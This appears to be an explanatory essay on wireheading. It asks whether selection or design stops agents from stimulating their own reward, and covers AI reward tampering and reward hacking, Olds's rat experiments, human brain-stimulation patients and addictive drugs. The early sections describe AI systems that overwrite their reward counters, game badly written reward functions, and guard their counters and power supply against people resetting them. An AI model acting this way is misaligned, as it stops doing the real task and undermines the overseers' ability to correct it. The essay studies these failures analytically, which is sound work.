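# Wireheading: whether selection or design keeps agents from stimulating their own reward directly

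## What wireheading is and why selection is expected to remove it

Wireheading means raising one's own reward by acting on the reward signal or its source, instead of achieving what the reward is supposed to track. The term covers people with electrodes in their brains, users of some drugs, and computer programs that overwrite their own scores. Many writers expect wireheading to stay rare. They usually argue that selection removes it, because animals that wirehead leave fewer descendants and developers scrap machines that do it. People often conflate this argument with a separate one about design, which is that a developer could build an agent whose own goals lead it to decline to wirehead.

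Both reasons depend on how reward works. In reinforcement learning an agent acts, a number comes back, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever came before a high number. The reward signal is that number or, in an animal, the brain activity that reinforces behaviour in the same way. The reward function is the rule that turns events into reward, such as "one point for each berry eaten". An agent of this kind usually aims at a sum over time,

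r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Berries do not appear in the sum. They matter only through the numbers they cause, and anything else that causes the same numbers will do as well.

If an animal finds berries rewarding, its reward signal can also be raised without any berries. An experimenter can put an electrode into the circuit that berries normally excite and give the animal a lever that switches on the current. Drugs can have a similar effect. Cocaine blocks the transporter that clears away dopamine, one of the circuit's chemical messengers, so the dopamine lingers. An altered gene could in principle keep the signal high from birth. If the forager is a simulated one, the program may find where its berry score is stored in memory and write a larger number there.

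Stimulating a brain with an electrode closely resembles overwriting a score. Bill Hibbard (2013) pointed out in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that a rat raises its reward through a wire by pressing a bar, and that a reinforcement learner can likewise take an action that raises the reward it observes. He added that the parallel is less exact for agents without a reward signal. The design argument uses this difference.

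The word "wireheading" comes from Larry Niven's science fiction. In his *Death by Ecstasy* (1969), set in 2123, an investigator finds an old friend dead in an armchair, grinning, with a transformer on his head that feeds current from a wall socket to the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven's stories refer to rats that James Olds and Peter Milner fitted with electrodes in the 1950s. They also contain a short version of the selection argument, which is that wireheading is so easy and so strong a habit that, over time, it removes people without self-control from the human population.

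### Where wireheading ends and other failures begin

An agent can get undeserved reward without wireheading. Stuart Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* (2019) illustrates the difference with an imaginary AI that controls the weather and is rewarded for raising air pressure. The AI might rewrite its internal reward counter, alter the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who decide what to send down the wire. It might also take over all the world's barometers and set them to read high, or build a small dome around each one and pump in air. Armstrong calls all of these clear wireheading. He is less sure about a case where the AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, because the pressure has gone up and the barometers are reading correctly, even though nobody wanted it done that way.

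Armstrong's definition depends on size. An agent wireheads when, instead of moving towards some goal G, it manipulates a narrow channel for measuring G, and the channel stops measuring G as a result. A counter, a wire, a few officials and the air around some barometers are all tiny compared with the atmosphere, but the carbon dioxide is not. Armstrong concedes that this leaves a grey zone. If the domes grow and merge until a single dome covers the planet, a clear case of wireheading becomes, with no obvious break, a clear case of something else. One reader replied that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build the medium-sized domes, so the series might never occur in practice. That reply helps with ideal planners, but agents that stumble on half-good strategies could end up anywhere along the series.

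Another reply recommended sorting the cases by what the agent interferes with, which gives a clearer distinction. Reward tampering is wireheading in an artificial agent: the agent changes its reward function, the inputs to that function or its output. Reward hacking is the wider class of scoring well in unintended ways, and it includes exploiting a badly written reward function without changing it. The carbon dioxide case is then reward hacking without tampering. The boat in CoastRunners, a racing game, is probably another example. A trained agent learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly because this kept raising its score. Armstrong notes that hitting targets is part of what a player is meant to do in the game. He would lean towards calling it wireheading if an agent raised its score by circling in SimCity, where the score stands for the health of a whole city.

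The distinction matters because a reward function that matches the real goal would fix only some of these failures. It would fix the boat and the carbon dioxide cases, but it would not stop an agent from overwriting the counter, which is just as easy when the rule is perfect.

No designer chose the goals of animals, so for them "what the reward exists to track" is shorthand for a history in which animals that enjoyed sugar left more young because sugar supplied energy. Artificial sweetener then counts as a hack that leaves the reward function unchanged, while cocaine interferes with the reward signal. Brian Tomasik (2014), an essayist who writes on how to reduce suffering, reports a friend's suggestion that society is drifting towards wireheading through junk food, video games and sex with birth control, though most of these are closer to hacking.

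The transhumanist writer David Pearce (2026), in *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, rejects the comparison between people and reward-hacking machines. He argues that a machine's reward stands in for an outside designer's goal, whereas organisms have no such designer, so raising a person's mood does not exploit a gap between a proxy and a goal. Pearce has a stake in this argument because he wants to raise mood by changing genes and does not want the plan called "wireheading". He is right that organisms have no designer, but the selection argument does not need one. It requires only that animals with a disturbed reward signal leave fewer offspring, which is an empirical question.

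### Why it worries people

In people, the obvious fear is self-neglect. Someone who can get the feeling of a good meal at the flick of a switch may stop eating, as Niven's dead man did. The other fear is loss of purpose. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a drug called soma keeps a whole society contented, static and loveless. Its citizens survive well enough, so there is no obvious way for selection to remove whatever is wrong with their lives.

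A machine that wireheads may merely be useless. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, describes reward as a counter in the agent's head and says that an AI which set its counter to the maximum and then did nothing more would be harmless. A powerful AI would be dangerous if it kept acting to stop people from undoing the change. An agent that maximizes its total reward over time gains little from a full counter today if someone resets it tomorrow, so it has reason to guard the counter, the power supply and itself. Tim Tyler, in *The Wirehead Problem*, makes the same point with heroin addicts, who have short-circuited their reward but still need cash for the next dose, which can lead to crime and violence.

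Tyler also applies the idea to money. Societies use money to reward productive work, but robbers and counterfeiters get it without doing that work. He thinks they remain a minority because of countermeasures, mainly the police. Wireheading can therefore be rare because others guard against it, rather than because of selection or the agents' own goals.

### The selection argument

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in some trait, their offspring inherit part of the difference, and the difference affects how many offspring they leave. Biologists measure its strength with a selection coefficient, s, the proportional advantage per generation of one inherited variant over another. In the simplest model, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. A variant with s = 0.01 takes about 920 generations to go from 1% of a population to 99%, or about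 23,000 years at 25 years per human generation. With s = 0.1, it takes about 96 generations, or 2,400 years.

Tomasik argues that reward signals motivate behaviour that helps an animal reproduce, but an animal that can fake these signals will work on faking them instead. Addicts who care more about the next dose than about food, sex or power are less likely to pass on their genes.

He sets the argument inside a history of goals. The simplest organisms have reflexes: too much heat on the skin, withdraw the limb. With reinforcement learning, a crayfish that gets shocks in one part of its tank learns to keep away from that part, and longer chains of association let animals avoid whatever tends to lead to harm. Some animals go further and form beliefs about how the world works. Such an animal may go out into the cold because it has seen another one digging and infers that there is food, and it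 can feel relief merely from believing itself safe. Last come animals that care about others. Tomasik writes a parent's goal as a weighted sum,

utility = 1 × own happiness + 0.5 × first child's happiness + 0.5 × second child's happiness,

with further terms for siblings, mates and friends. Parents of this kind spread because children carry their genes.

The barriers to wireheading differ between simple learners and animals with beliefs. Simple learners do not know how to fake their reward signals, although they may stumble on a drug. If the drug is common where they live, Tomasik expects selection to favour those that get little reward from it. Boredom also helps, since a learner that never tired of one source of reward might keep at it until it died of exhaustion or thirst. Animals with beliefs could also wirehead through false beliefs, which could be as rewarding as true ones, but they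 cannot change their beliefs at will. Prey chased by a predator cannot persuade itself that it is resting on a beach. Tomasik mentions exceptions such as wishful thinking, superstitious rituals, and people who join a cult because they expect to end up believing what it teaches.

Boredom may not give much protection against wireheading. In *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering* (1999), the first version of his essay, Pearce claims that food, drink and sex pall but direct stimulation of the reward centres never does. If he is right, the boredom that selection produced acts upstream of the electrode, and the current bypasses it. Evidence that boredom stops an animal from eating too many berries would then not show that it prevents wireheading.

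That essay also explains why pleasure attaches to events. Highs and lows about nothing would not have helped spread genes, so natural selection tied them to how an animal perceives the world and what it expects to follow from its actions. Pearce treats the common revulsion at becoming a "wirehead rat" as one product of this selection. In a 2007 talk reprinted in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (Pearce, 2017), he applies this reasoning to the future and concludes that wireheading is "not an evolutionarily stable solution". Newcomers who abstained would outcompete a population of wireheads, because wireheads do not want to raise baby wireheads. Constant stimulation would also leave wireheads insensitive to their surroundings.

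A few lines later, Pearce partly retracts this dismissal. He writes that it "may be too quick", since people in the far future might leave everything unpleasant or dull to computers and robots and enjoy uniform bliss themselves. This is speculative, as he says, but it shows that the dismissal assumes the work wireheads neglect, including raising children, will stay undone. Wireheads lose out only if that is true.

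The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the argument to machines in a February 2014 conversation that Tomasik records. Asked whether AIs were likely to wirehead, Schmidhuber replied that the ones that do not would be the ones to survive, and that he knew many examples of intelligences that refuse. His first point is about selection, but the refusals are evidence about how particular minds work and could occur without selection.

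### Six conditions

The general argument concerns a selector, meaning whatever determines which agents continue. In nature the selector is reproduction, in a simulation it is a fitness score, and for AI it is a training process, a developer or a market. Selection will remove wireheading if the following six conditions hold.

1. **Wireheading lowers reproduction or retention.** An addiction that kills people at twenty does this. A habit that takes hold at sixty, after the children have grown up, may not, and neither would Pearce's bliss with robots in the nursery. For a machine the question is whether anyone drops it on account of the habit.

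2. **Agents differ in how prone they are to it.** Among a thousand identical copies of one program there is nothing to choose between, however badly all of them behave.

3. **The difference passes to descendants or copies.** A person who abstains because no dealer lives nearby hands down no resistance. Copying a program's code transmits whatever caution is in the code, and none of what the program had picked up in a memory that someone then wipes.

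4. **Exposure lasts long enough.** A drug that chemists first made a century ago has had about four human generations to act. Even at s = 0.1, four generations take a resistant variant from 1% of the population to about 1.5%.

5. **Rivals exist.** Selection replaces one kind of agent with another, so there has to be another. If a whole species took to the wire at once, the likelier outcome would be extinction than resistance. A single dominant AI with no competitors would be under no selection of this kind either.

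6. **The selector measures something the agent cannot fake.** Nature does well here, since no electrode conjures up living grandchildren. A score in a computer is another matter. If a training process keeps whichever program reports the highest number, and programs can write to the number, then selection favours the wireheads.

If inheritance is slow or rivals are few, selection is weak and wireheading persists. But if agents can fake the score used to select them, selection makes wireheading more common, and stronger selection does so faster. Schmidhuber's remark assumes that survival among machines depends on real performance, which is what developers want.

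### The design argument

Selection needs a population and successive generations, but design, if it works, prevents wireheading in a single agent from the first time it is switched on. The idea is to give the agent a world-directed goal, which concerns the world outside it rather than its reward signal, and to have it judge every plan by its current goals, including plans that would change those goals.

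The usual illustration is the experience machine, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine would give people a lifetime of whatever experiences they liked, none of them real, and many people say they would not plug in. Tomasik adapts the machine so that users believe that they, their families and the world are all perfectly happy, and he uses his weighted sum to explain why people refuse. The machine satisfies the term for the user's own happiness, but it does nothing for the user's children, who have lost a parent, or for friends, or for anyone who might have benefited from work the user will now never do.

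As an invented example, suppose a mother and her two children each have a happiness of 6. She gives her own happiness a weight of 1 and each child's a weight of 0.5, so her total is 12. In the machine she would be at 10, but her abandoned children would fall to 1 each, for a total of 11, so she declines. If someone plugged her in against her will, she would believe that the children were also at 10, the total would look like 20 to her, and she would have no complaint. Whether she favors the machine therefore depends on whether she evaluates it using her beliefs from before she enters or after.

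In the same example, if the machine raises her own happiness to 12 instead of 10, the total inside comes to 13 and she goes in. Caring about others raises the amount of reward needed to make an agent wirehead, but some amount will be enough if the agent gives any weight to its own reward and that reward has no ceiling. Refusing the machine also doesn't always show care for others, since some people who refuse may just be attached to the life they already have.

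Tomasik argues that whether an AI wireheads depends on how it evaluates the plan to do so. An AI that could rewrite its own code to report maximal reward forever would give that plan the highest possible score if it judged the plan with the rewritten code. If it instead used its present code and beliefs, it would foresee that it would stop working on the outside world, and would rate the plan very low. He concludes that a capable AI with goals about the world should not wirehead on purpose and should also take care not to do it by accident. Its designer would have to keep the part of the system that chooses actions from interfering with the part that forms beliefs. Since an AI may need to modify itself to get smarter, the unmodified parts would have to vet each change.

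Tyler presents much the same solution, crediting Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with pioneering it, but he is more worried about whether anyone can carry it out. An agent must judge changes by its current goals, and those goals must also describe the state its maker wants, not a stand-in for it. A superintelligent machine asked to cool the planet, with success defined by thermometer readings, may drop the thermometers into liquid nitrogen. A machine asked to find prime numbers, with the tally kept in a counter, may increment the counter without testing any numbers. An agent with either goal could defend it against every change and still wirehead, because the goal was defined by the signal from the start.

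Tyler dismisses two easier remedies. One is to wall off the part of the machine that holds its goals, but this sets the maker against a superintelligent opponent. The other is to make the machine feel revulsion at the thought of altering its goals, but this gives it a motive to hire somebody else to alter them. He adds that nobody has proved that real systems will behave as if they had stable goals once they can modify themselves, and that there is little experimental evidence either way.

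People who would refuse the experience machine can't show whether design alone is enough to prevent wireheading, because they descend from a long line of animals that selection had already shaped. If Pearce is right about revulsion, selection also produced the refusal. Tomasik asks whether wireheading is rare only because selection has removed it, or whether it would be rare even among newly created agents. He isn't confident of the answer, but he guesses that it would be fairly rare, because most agents are either too simple to discover how to do it or clever enough to see that it would defeat their goals.

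That leaves out an agent whose goal is the reward signal itself and that is clever enough to find it. Such an agent would wirehead on purpose, and given its goal, it would be right to. Tyler thinks that systems trained by reinforcement learning are especially likely to be vulnerable. Tomasik himself mentions hearing of real AIs that had wireheaded themselves, and allows that wireheading may be more common than reasoning in advance suggests.

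## Rats and patients with electrodes in the reward system

The first laboratory wirehead was a rat whose electrode missed its target. In 1953 James Olds, a psychologist who had just come to McGill University in Montreal, wanted to stimulate a region of the rat's midbrain that helps to control sleep, but in this animal the electrode landed in a nerve pathway from a different part of the brain. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) quotes his account of what followed. Olds put the rat in a large box and sent a mild current into its brain each time it visited one corner. It kept going back. By the second day he could steer it to almost any spot in the box by rewarding each step in the right direction. He then kept food from it for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze, with mash at the end of both arms and the current available halfway along the right one. The rat learned to go to the halfway point,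 stopped there, and never went on to the food.

### Giving the rat a lever

Olds then worked with Peter Milner, a graduate student who knew how to implant electrodes, and they let the rats control the current. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, tested 15 male rats in a box with a large lever that closed the circuit. According to NeuWrite West's neuroscience blog post *Olds & Milner, 1954*, for three hours each press delivered current, and for the next half hour the lever did nothing. The experimenters divided the session into 30-second periods and calculated the share in which the rat pressed at least once.

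The scores below come from SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes for school students. The notes are a second-hand source, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate.

| Electrode site | Rats | Time responding, current on | Time responding, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
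| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |

The septal area, near the middle of the forebrain, gave the clearest result. Rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, a relay for hearing, pressed the lever only when it delivered no current, so the current there was probably unpleasant. The results from the tegmentum are hard to interpret because the ranges of lever pressing with and without current were almost the same. Most sites were tested in a single rat.

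This scoring doesn't show how fast a rat pressed, since one press in 30 seconds counted the same as 50. Olds reported that the first rat to use the lever pressed about once every five seconds, or 720 times an hour, after two to five minutes of learning. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. One shock from the experimenter started it pressing again, and Olds could repeat the cycle as often as he liked.

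Cutting the current ended the lever-pressing within minutes, but the rats still remembered the stimulation. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) describes rats that ran a maze for current over four days. Their average time on the first run of each day, before they had received any stimulation, fell from over 100 seconds to about 50, then 30, then 12. The idea that lever-pressing was a kind of seizure, with each shock jerking the animal into the next press, would not explain why a rat hurried through a maze towards a shock it had last felt the day before.

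### Seven thousand presses an hour

Olds reports that these rats pressed the pedal as often as 7,000 times an hour, or almost twice a second. That often-quoted figure was a maximum from one site, near the interpeduncular nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the midbrain. In the hypothalamus, which sits at the base of the brain and regulates hunger, thirst and hormones, rates of around 5,000 an hour were common in the posterior part, and rates in the anterior part ran from 400 to 1,100. Further forward in the brain, they ranged from about 3,000 down to about 200 an hour. A rat whose pedal did nothing stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay beside the only opening in the box, and at most five times an hour after that.

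Rewarding sites were common. In an early attempt at a random sample, Olds and his colleagues placed 76 electrodes across the midbrain and forebrain of rats. The rats worked to get current at 36 of them, worked to avoid it at 11, and showed no preference at the other 29.

Popular accounts tend to combine the fastest pressing rate with the longest session. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook caption, states that some rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour. Both figures have a basis in Olds's work, but multiplying them gives 120,000 presses a day. The steady 5,000 an hour that Olds charted in 1958 came from a rat that had access to the pedal for one hour a day. His example of a long session is a rat that pressed a little over 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

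How long rats kept stimulating themselves depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus continued for as long as they physically could, while those with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down sharply. One rat with a septal electrode pressed the lever 1,000 times a day whether it had access for one hour or all 24. Pearce's claim that direct stimulation never loses its appeal therefore holds only for some electrode sites.

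Hunger and hormones also affected how much rats worked for the current. At some sites, hungry rats pressed more than full ones. One castrated rat, with an electrode in the caudate nucleus, ignored even a strong current when its testosterone was low, but worked for a weak one after an injection of the hormone. Across 16 animals, testosterone tended to lower the pressing rate at sites where hunger raised it. Olds concluded that the reward system has parts that serve particular needs, such as food and sex. An electrode in one of those parts lets a rat get the reward without finding food, but how much it wants the current still depends on its bodily state.

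### Did the rats press until they died?

In Olds's 48-hour sessions, exhausted rats eventually slept. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, ran a much longer trial, giving one rat access to the current around the clock for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 840,000 in total. The experimenters ended the test and saw no sign that the rat would have stopped. A rat cannot live 20 days without water, so this one must have left the lever to drink, and very probably to eat and sleep too. This was only one animal, but it did not press itself to death despite having unlimited access to the current.

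The report of rats starving themselves comes from a different experiment. Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, let rats press a lever for food for only one hour a day. During that hour, the rats could also press a second lever for current. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for current instead of food, to the point of starvation. Those with septal electrodes kept pressing for food. A rat that chose the current could not make up the missed meal in the other 23 hours, as the rat with 20 days of access presumably could.

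The strength of the current also mattered. Morgan and Mogenson found in 1966 that thirsty rats preferred a strong current to water, but preferred water to a weaker current. So the rats were comparing two rewards and choosing the larger. Olds had earlier measured how much pain rats would endure for stimulation. He made them cross an electrified grid between two levers, with three stimulations available at each, and raised the shock to their feet until they refused. Well-fed rats endured far stronger shocks for the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal. He estimated that the drive for stimulation was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

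A cage with a full food hopper is more artificial than Routtenberg and Lindy's one-hour schedule, so the schedule is not a good reason to dismiss their result. Wild rats have to search for food, and time spent on one activity is lost to others. A wild rat that could stimulate itself anywhere would face conditions closer to the one-hour schedule than to the 20-day test, and would probably leave few young. The legend is wrong about what happened in Olds's boxes, but the assumption that this kind of wireheading would reduce reproductive success in the wild looks sound. It remains an inference, since these experimenters counted lever presses rather than offspring.

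### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, have argued since the late 1980s that a rat pressing a lever 2,000 times an hour does not show that the rat is enjoying itself. They separate wanting, the drive to obtain something, from liking, the pleasure of having it, and hold that the two depend on partly separate brain systems.

*Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reported that every rat whose electrode made it eat also stimulated itself at a high rate. Olds had seen a similar pattern. Rats usually pressed extremely fast for current at sites where it increased eating, and much more slowly at sites where it seemed to reduce hunger. These results were odd because psychologists of the time mostly thought of reward as relief from a drive, so that food rewards a hungry animal by ending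 its hunger. On that theory, a rat should not work for a current that makes it hungrier.

In *What psychological process mediates feeding evoked by electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus?* (1991), Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested whether the current makes rats eat by making food taste better. They judged how much the rats liked a taste by their faces. A rat given sugar water licks its lips, and a rat given something bitter gapes and shakes its head; human babies react in much the same way. Berridge and Valenstein chose rats that ate when the current came on, put small amounts of liquid into their mouths, and compared their reactions with the current on and off. The current made the rats eat, but it did not make them like the food more. It did not increase their reactions to pleasant tastes, and if anything, they showed more signs of disgust.

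Experiments on dopamine also separate wanting a reward from liking it. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, describe rats that had lost up to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. These rats would starve amid food unless fed by tube, yet they still licked their lips normally at sugar. Susana Peciña and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, studied mice with a mutation that leaves extra dopamine between their nerve cells. These mice ran to a sweet reward more readily than ordinary mice but showed no more facial signs of pleasure.

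The most extreme separation of wanting from liking comes from a study that used light instead of electric current. Shelley Warlow and colleagues (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, made certain cells in rats' brains sensitive to a laser and switched it on whenever the rats touched a rod that shocked them. Some rats kept returning to the rod and shocking themselves, though it is hard to believe that they liked it.

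Facial reactions show how much a rat likes a taste, but not how much it likes the stimulation itself. A rat might like sugar no more than usual during stimulation and still enjoy the stimulation. Berridge and Robinson's results therefore leave the claim that the rats felt bliss unsupported, but they don't show that the rats were miserable. Settling the question requires a subject who can describe how the stimulation feels.

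Whether the electrode produces craving or bliss makes no difference to the selection argument. Selection acts on what an animal does, and a rat that misses its meals starves in either case. Lever-pressing also counts as wireheading either way, since the current reinforces it. The distinction matters more to someone deciding whether to become a wirehead, because a person who chose the electrode to be happy might get little more than a strong urge to press a button.

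### Patients who held the switch

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in patients' brains in the 1950s. *Electrical self-stimulation of the brain in man* (1963) describes two men who wore a box of buttons on their belts, each button wired to a different brain site. One, an epileptic called B-10, said that a button for the septal region felt good and gave him a sense of building towards orgasm. But he most often pressed a button that stimulated his thalamus. It brought him close to recalling a memory he could never quite grasp, which frustrated him, and he kept pressing in the hope of getting it back. Counting presses, as Olds did with rats, would have wrongly identified this button as the most pleasant.

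Charles Moan and Heath described Heath's best-known patient, B-19, in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (1972). He was 24 and had epilepsy, depression and a history of drug use. Given control of the current, he stimulated himself as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session, or about 500 times an hour, a slower rate than that of Olds's first rat. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and when the staff took the device away, he protested and pleaded for a few more presses.

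Moan and Heath's treatment was meant to make a gay man heterosexual, an aim given in the paper's title. They showed him pornographic films, stimulated his brain, and arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute in the laboratory while they recorded from the electrodes. The man was a psychiatric patient in the experimenters' care, and the operation offered him no proven benefit. It is doubtful that he could have refused freely.

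The case is also poor evidence. It concerns one man, with no comparison condition, and the people who described his reactions were defending a theory and reporting a conversion. Berridge (2003), in *Pleasures of the brain*, doubts that the electrode gave B-19 much pleasure. The description of overwhelming euphoria comes from Moan and Heath, and the patient's recorded behaviour is consistent with the current making him want sex and more stimulation. That reading can't be confirmed now either. The case does establish that a person, like a rat, will press a button repeatedly for stimulation, and will object when someone removes it.

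A later case is better documented, and the patient's experience is harder to interpret as bliss. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a woman in her forties who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She could adjust the stimulator at home, and certain settings produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to increase the current. Over time, the self-stimulation led to anxiety attacks and long periods when she did almost nothing. She begged her family several times to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded the stimulator back.

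Those requests bear on the design argument. When the stimulator was out of her hands, the woman judged her future by goals that included her family and her health, and she took a sensible precaution. It failed because she could still reverse it. An agent that judges wireheading by its current goals is protected only while those goals control its behavior, and in her case a few hours without stimulation were enough to displace them.

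Journals publish cases like hers because they are striking. By 1986, surgeons had implanted electrodes to treat pain in many other patients, and most did not use them compulsively. Her case shows that compulsive use can happen in a person, but not how often it does.

### Deep brain stimulation and who sets the current

Surgeons now routinely implant electrodes in the brain, mostly for Parkinson's disease. In deep brain stimulation, a wire runs under the skin from the electrode to a battery-powered pulse generator in the chest. A clinician programs the strength, length and frequency of the pulses. Many patients have a remote control, but it usually only lets them switch the device off, choose between programs, or change the strength within limits the clinic has set.

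Some targets of deep brain stimulation lie in the reward system. In 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed stimulation for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, under an exemption for rare conditions. The electrodes sit close to the nucleus accumbens, a cluster of cells that receives much of the brain's dopamine and that rats will work to stimulate. If current there reliably produced bliss, it should be a very effective treatment for depression. Darin Dougherty and colleagues (2015) tested this in a randomized trial with 30 depressed patients. After 16 weeks, 3 of the 15 patients with the current on had improved substantially, as had 2 of the 14 whose devices were off. Later trials with other targets and more careful adjustment have given some better results, but nobody has reported that stimulation reliably produces bliss.

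One reason may be that these patients have no lever to press. Heath's patients got a pulse when they pressed one, so the pulse reinforced pressing. A modern stimulator usually runs all day whatever the patient is doing, so it doesn't reinforce any particular behavior. The only behavior it could reinforce is turning up the current, which the clinician controls.

Patients sometimes ask for more stimulation. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a 33-year-old German man who had electrodes implanted in his nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He grew happier as his doctors raised the voltage in steps, but at the highest setting he found the happiness overwhelming and thought it was too much. However, before going home he asked them to leave the device a little higher than his symptoms required so he would feel somewhat better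 than normal in the following weeks, and they declined.

Unlike a wirehead who wants only the maximum, this man turned it down after briefly experiencing it and asked only to be slightly more cheerful. The doctors' decision to refuse is debatable, since they had no evidence that this would harm him. His single request in a clinic also shows little about what he would have done if he could adjust the stimulation himself at home, as the woman in Portenoy's report could.

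Newer devices take part of the control away from the clinician without giving it to the patient. In February 2025 the FDA approved a Medtronic stimulator that reads electrical rhythms in the brains of people with Parkinson's disease and adjusts its own output within limits that a clinician sets. *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Katherine Scangos and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar, earlier device used in one severely depressed woman. Whenever it detected a pattern of brain activity associated with her worst symptoms, it stimulated a region next to the nucleus accumbens for six seconds, up to a limit of about half an hour a day.

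In principle, a design like this could reinforce depression, because a burst that was rewarding would strengthen the depressed person's brain activity that came just before it. Her depression lifted instead, so either the bursts were not rewarding in that sense or their direct effect on her mood was stronger. As more devices adjust themselves, the choice of signal and the upper limit will prevent excessive stimulation, as a doctor's refusal does now.

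### Why selection had nothing to act on

These cases give no sign that evolution equipped rats or people to resist an electrode. Rats took to stimulating themselves within minutes, at almost half the sites in Olds's sample, and the patients who had a button pressed it. This is expected, because their ancestors never encountered electrodes. Of the six conditions for selection to remove wireheading, exposure is therefore the one that plainly fails.

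Rats seem to have the heritable variation needed to evolve resistance to self-stimulation. In *Selection for High and for Low Rates of Self-Stimulation in Rats*, Israel Lieblich, Edna Cohen and Avigdor Beiles (1978) bred one line from rats that stimulated themselves often and another from rats that did so rarely. The two lines diverged over the generations. A population that lived with electrodes for long enough could probably evolve some resistance if the rats that stimulated themselves more had fewer offspring as a result.

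Laboratory experiments never provided a population of rats in which selection could act against self-stimulation. Olds and Milner killed their rats after testing to find the tip of each electrode under a microscope, so rats that ignored the lever left no more descendants than rats that pressed it constantly.

So few people have brain stimulators that selection for resistance to wireheading would be negligible even if the effect on each patient were drastic. Suppose that a quarter of a million people had stimulators, about one in 33,000 of the world's population, and that every one of them without a certain resistance gene became a wirehead and had no children. The gene's selective advantage (s) would be the share of people exposed multiplied by the loss each suffers, or about 0.00003. At that rate the gene would need some 300,000 generations, or more than seven million years, to spread from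 1% of people to 99%. The real advantage would be far smaller, because most patients have Parkinson's disease and are past the age of having children, and hardly any of them wirehead.

Lack of access has kept this form of wireheading rare. Wild animals have no electrodes. People need surgery to open the skull, which risks bleeding in the brain and costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a clinic then decides how much current they get. Like the police in Tyler's example of counterfeit money, these barriers protect people whose own dispositions might not. They last only as long as the technology stays difficult. Ali Rezai and colleagues (2025), in *Focused Ultrasound Neuromodulation*, sent ultrasound through the intact skull to the nucleus accumbens of eight people with severe opioid addiction. The patients reported less craving afterwards, the opposite of what happened to the woman with the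 dial. But the method needs no implant, so if someone finds settings that people will work to repeat, surgery will no longer be a barrier.

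## Drugs, and the genes that make alcohol unpleasant

Drugs can act on the reward system without surgery, and people have used some of them for thousands of years. If natural selection has made humans resistant to any kind of wireheading, it is probably drug use.

Dopamine cells in the midbrain send fibres to the nucleus accumbens, and most addictive drugs raise the dopamine level there. *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution* (Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein, 2008) describes the main ways they do this. Cocaine and amphetamine act directly on the dopamine fibres. Heroin and morphine silence neighbouring cells that normally restrain the dopamine cells, so the dopamine cells fire more. Nicotine excites the dopamine cells directly and also stimulates other cells that excite them.

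Dopamine cells respond mainly to surprise. They fire when an animal gets more than it expected, do nothing special when it gets what it expected, and slow down when an expected reward fails to arrive. Models of learning use the same quantity:

error = reward received − reward expected

new expectation = old expectation + α × error

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.5 and a berry is worth 10, an animal that at first expects nothing will come to expect 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and the error shrinks towards zero. The neuroscientist David Redish proposed in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004) that drugs prevent the error from shrinking to zero, because they raise dopamine however much the animal expected. If every dose produces an error of at least 2, the expectation rises by at least 1 per dose and never levels off.

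Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, trained rats to associate a signal with cocaine, then added a second signal alongside it. When the reward is food, rats learn little about the second signal because they already expect the food. If cocaine always came as a surprise, as the simplest version of Redish's model implies, the rats should have learned about the second signal, but they mostly did not. That version is therefore probably wrong for cocaine, although the drug does raise dopamine by a route that food does not use.

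### Are drugs new?

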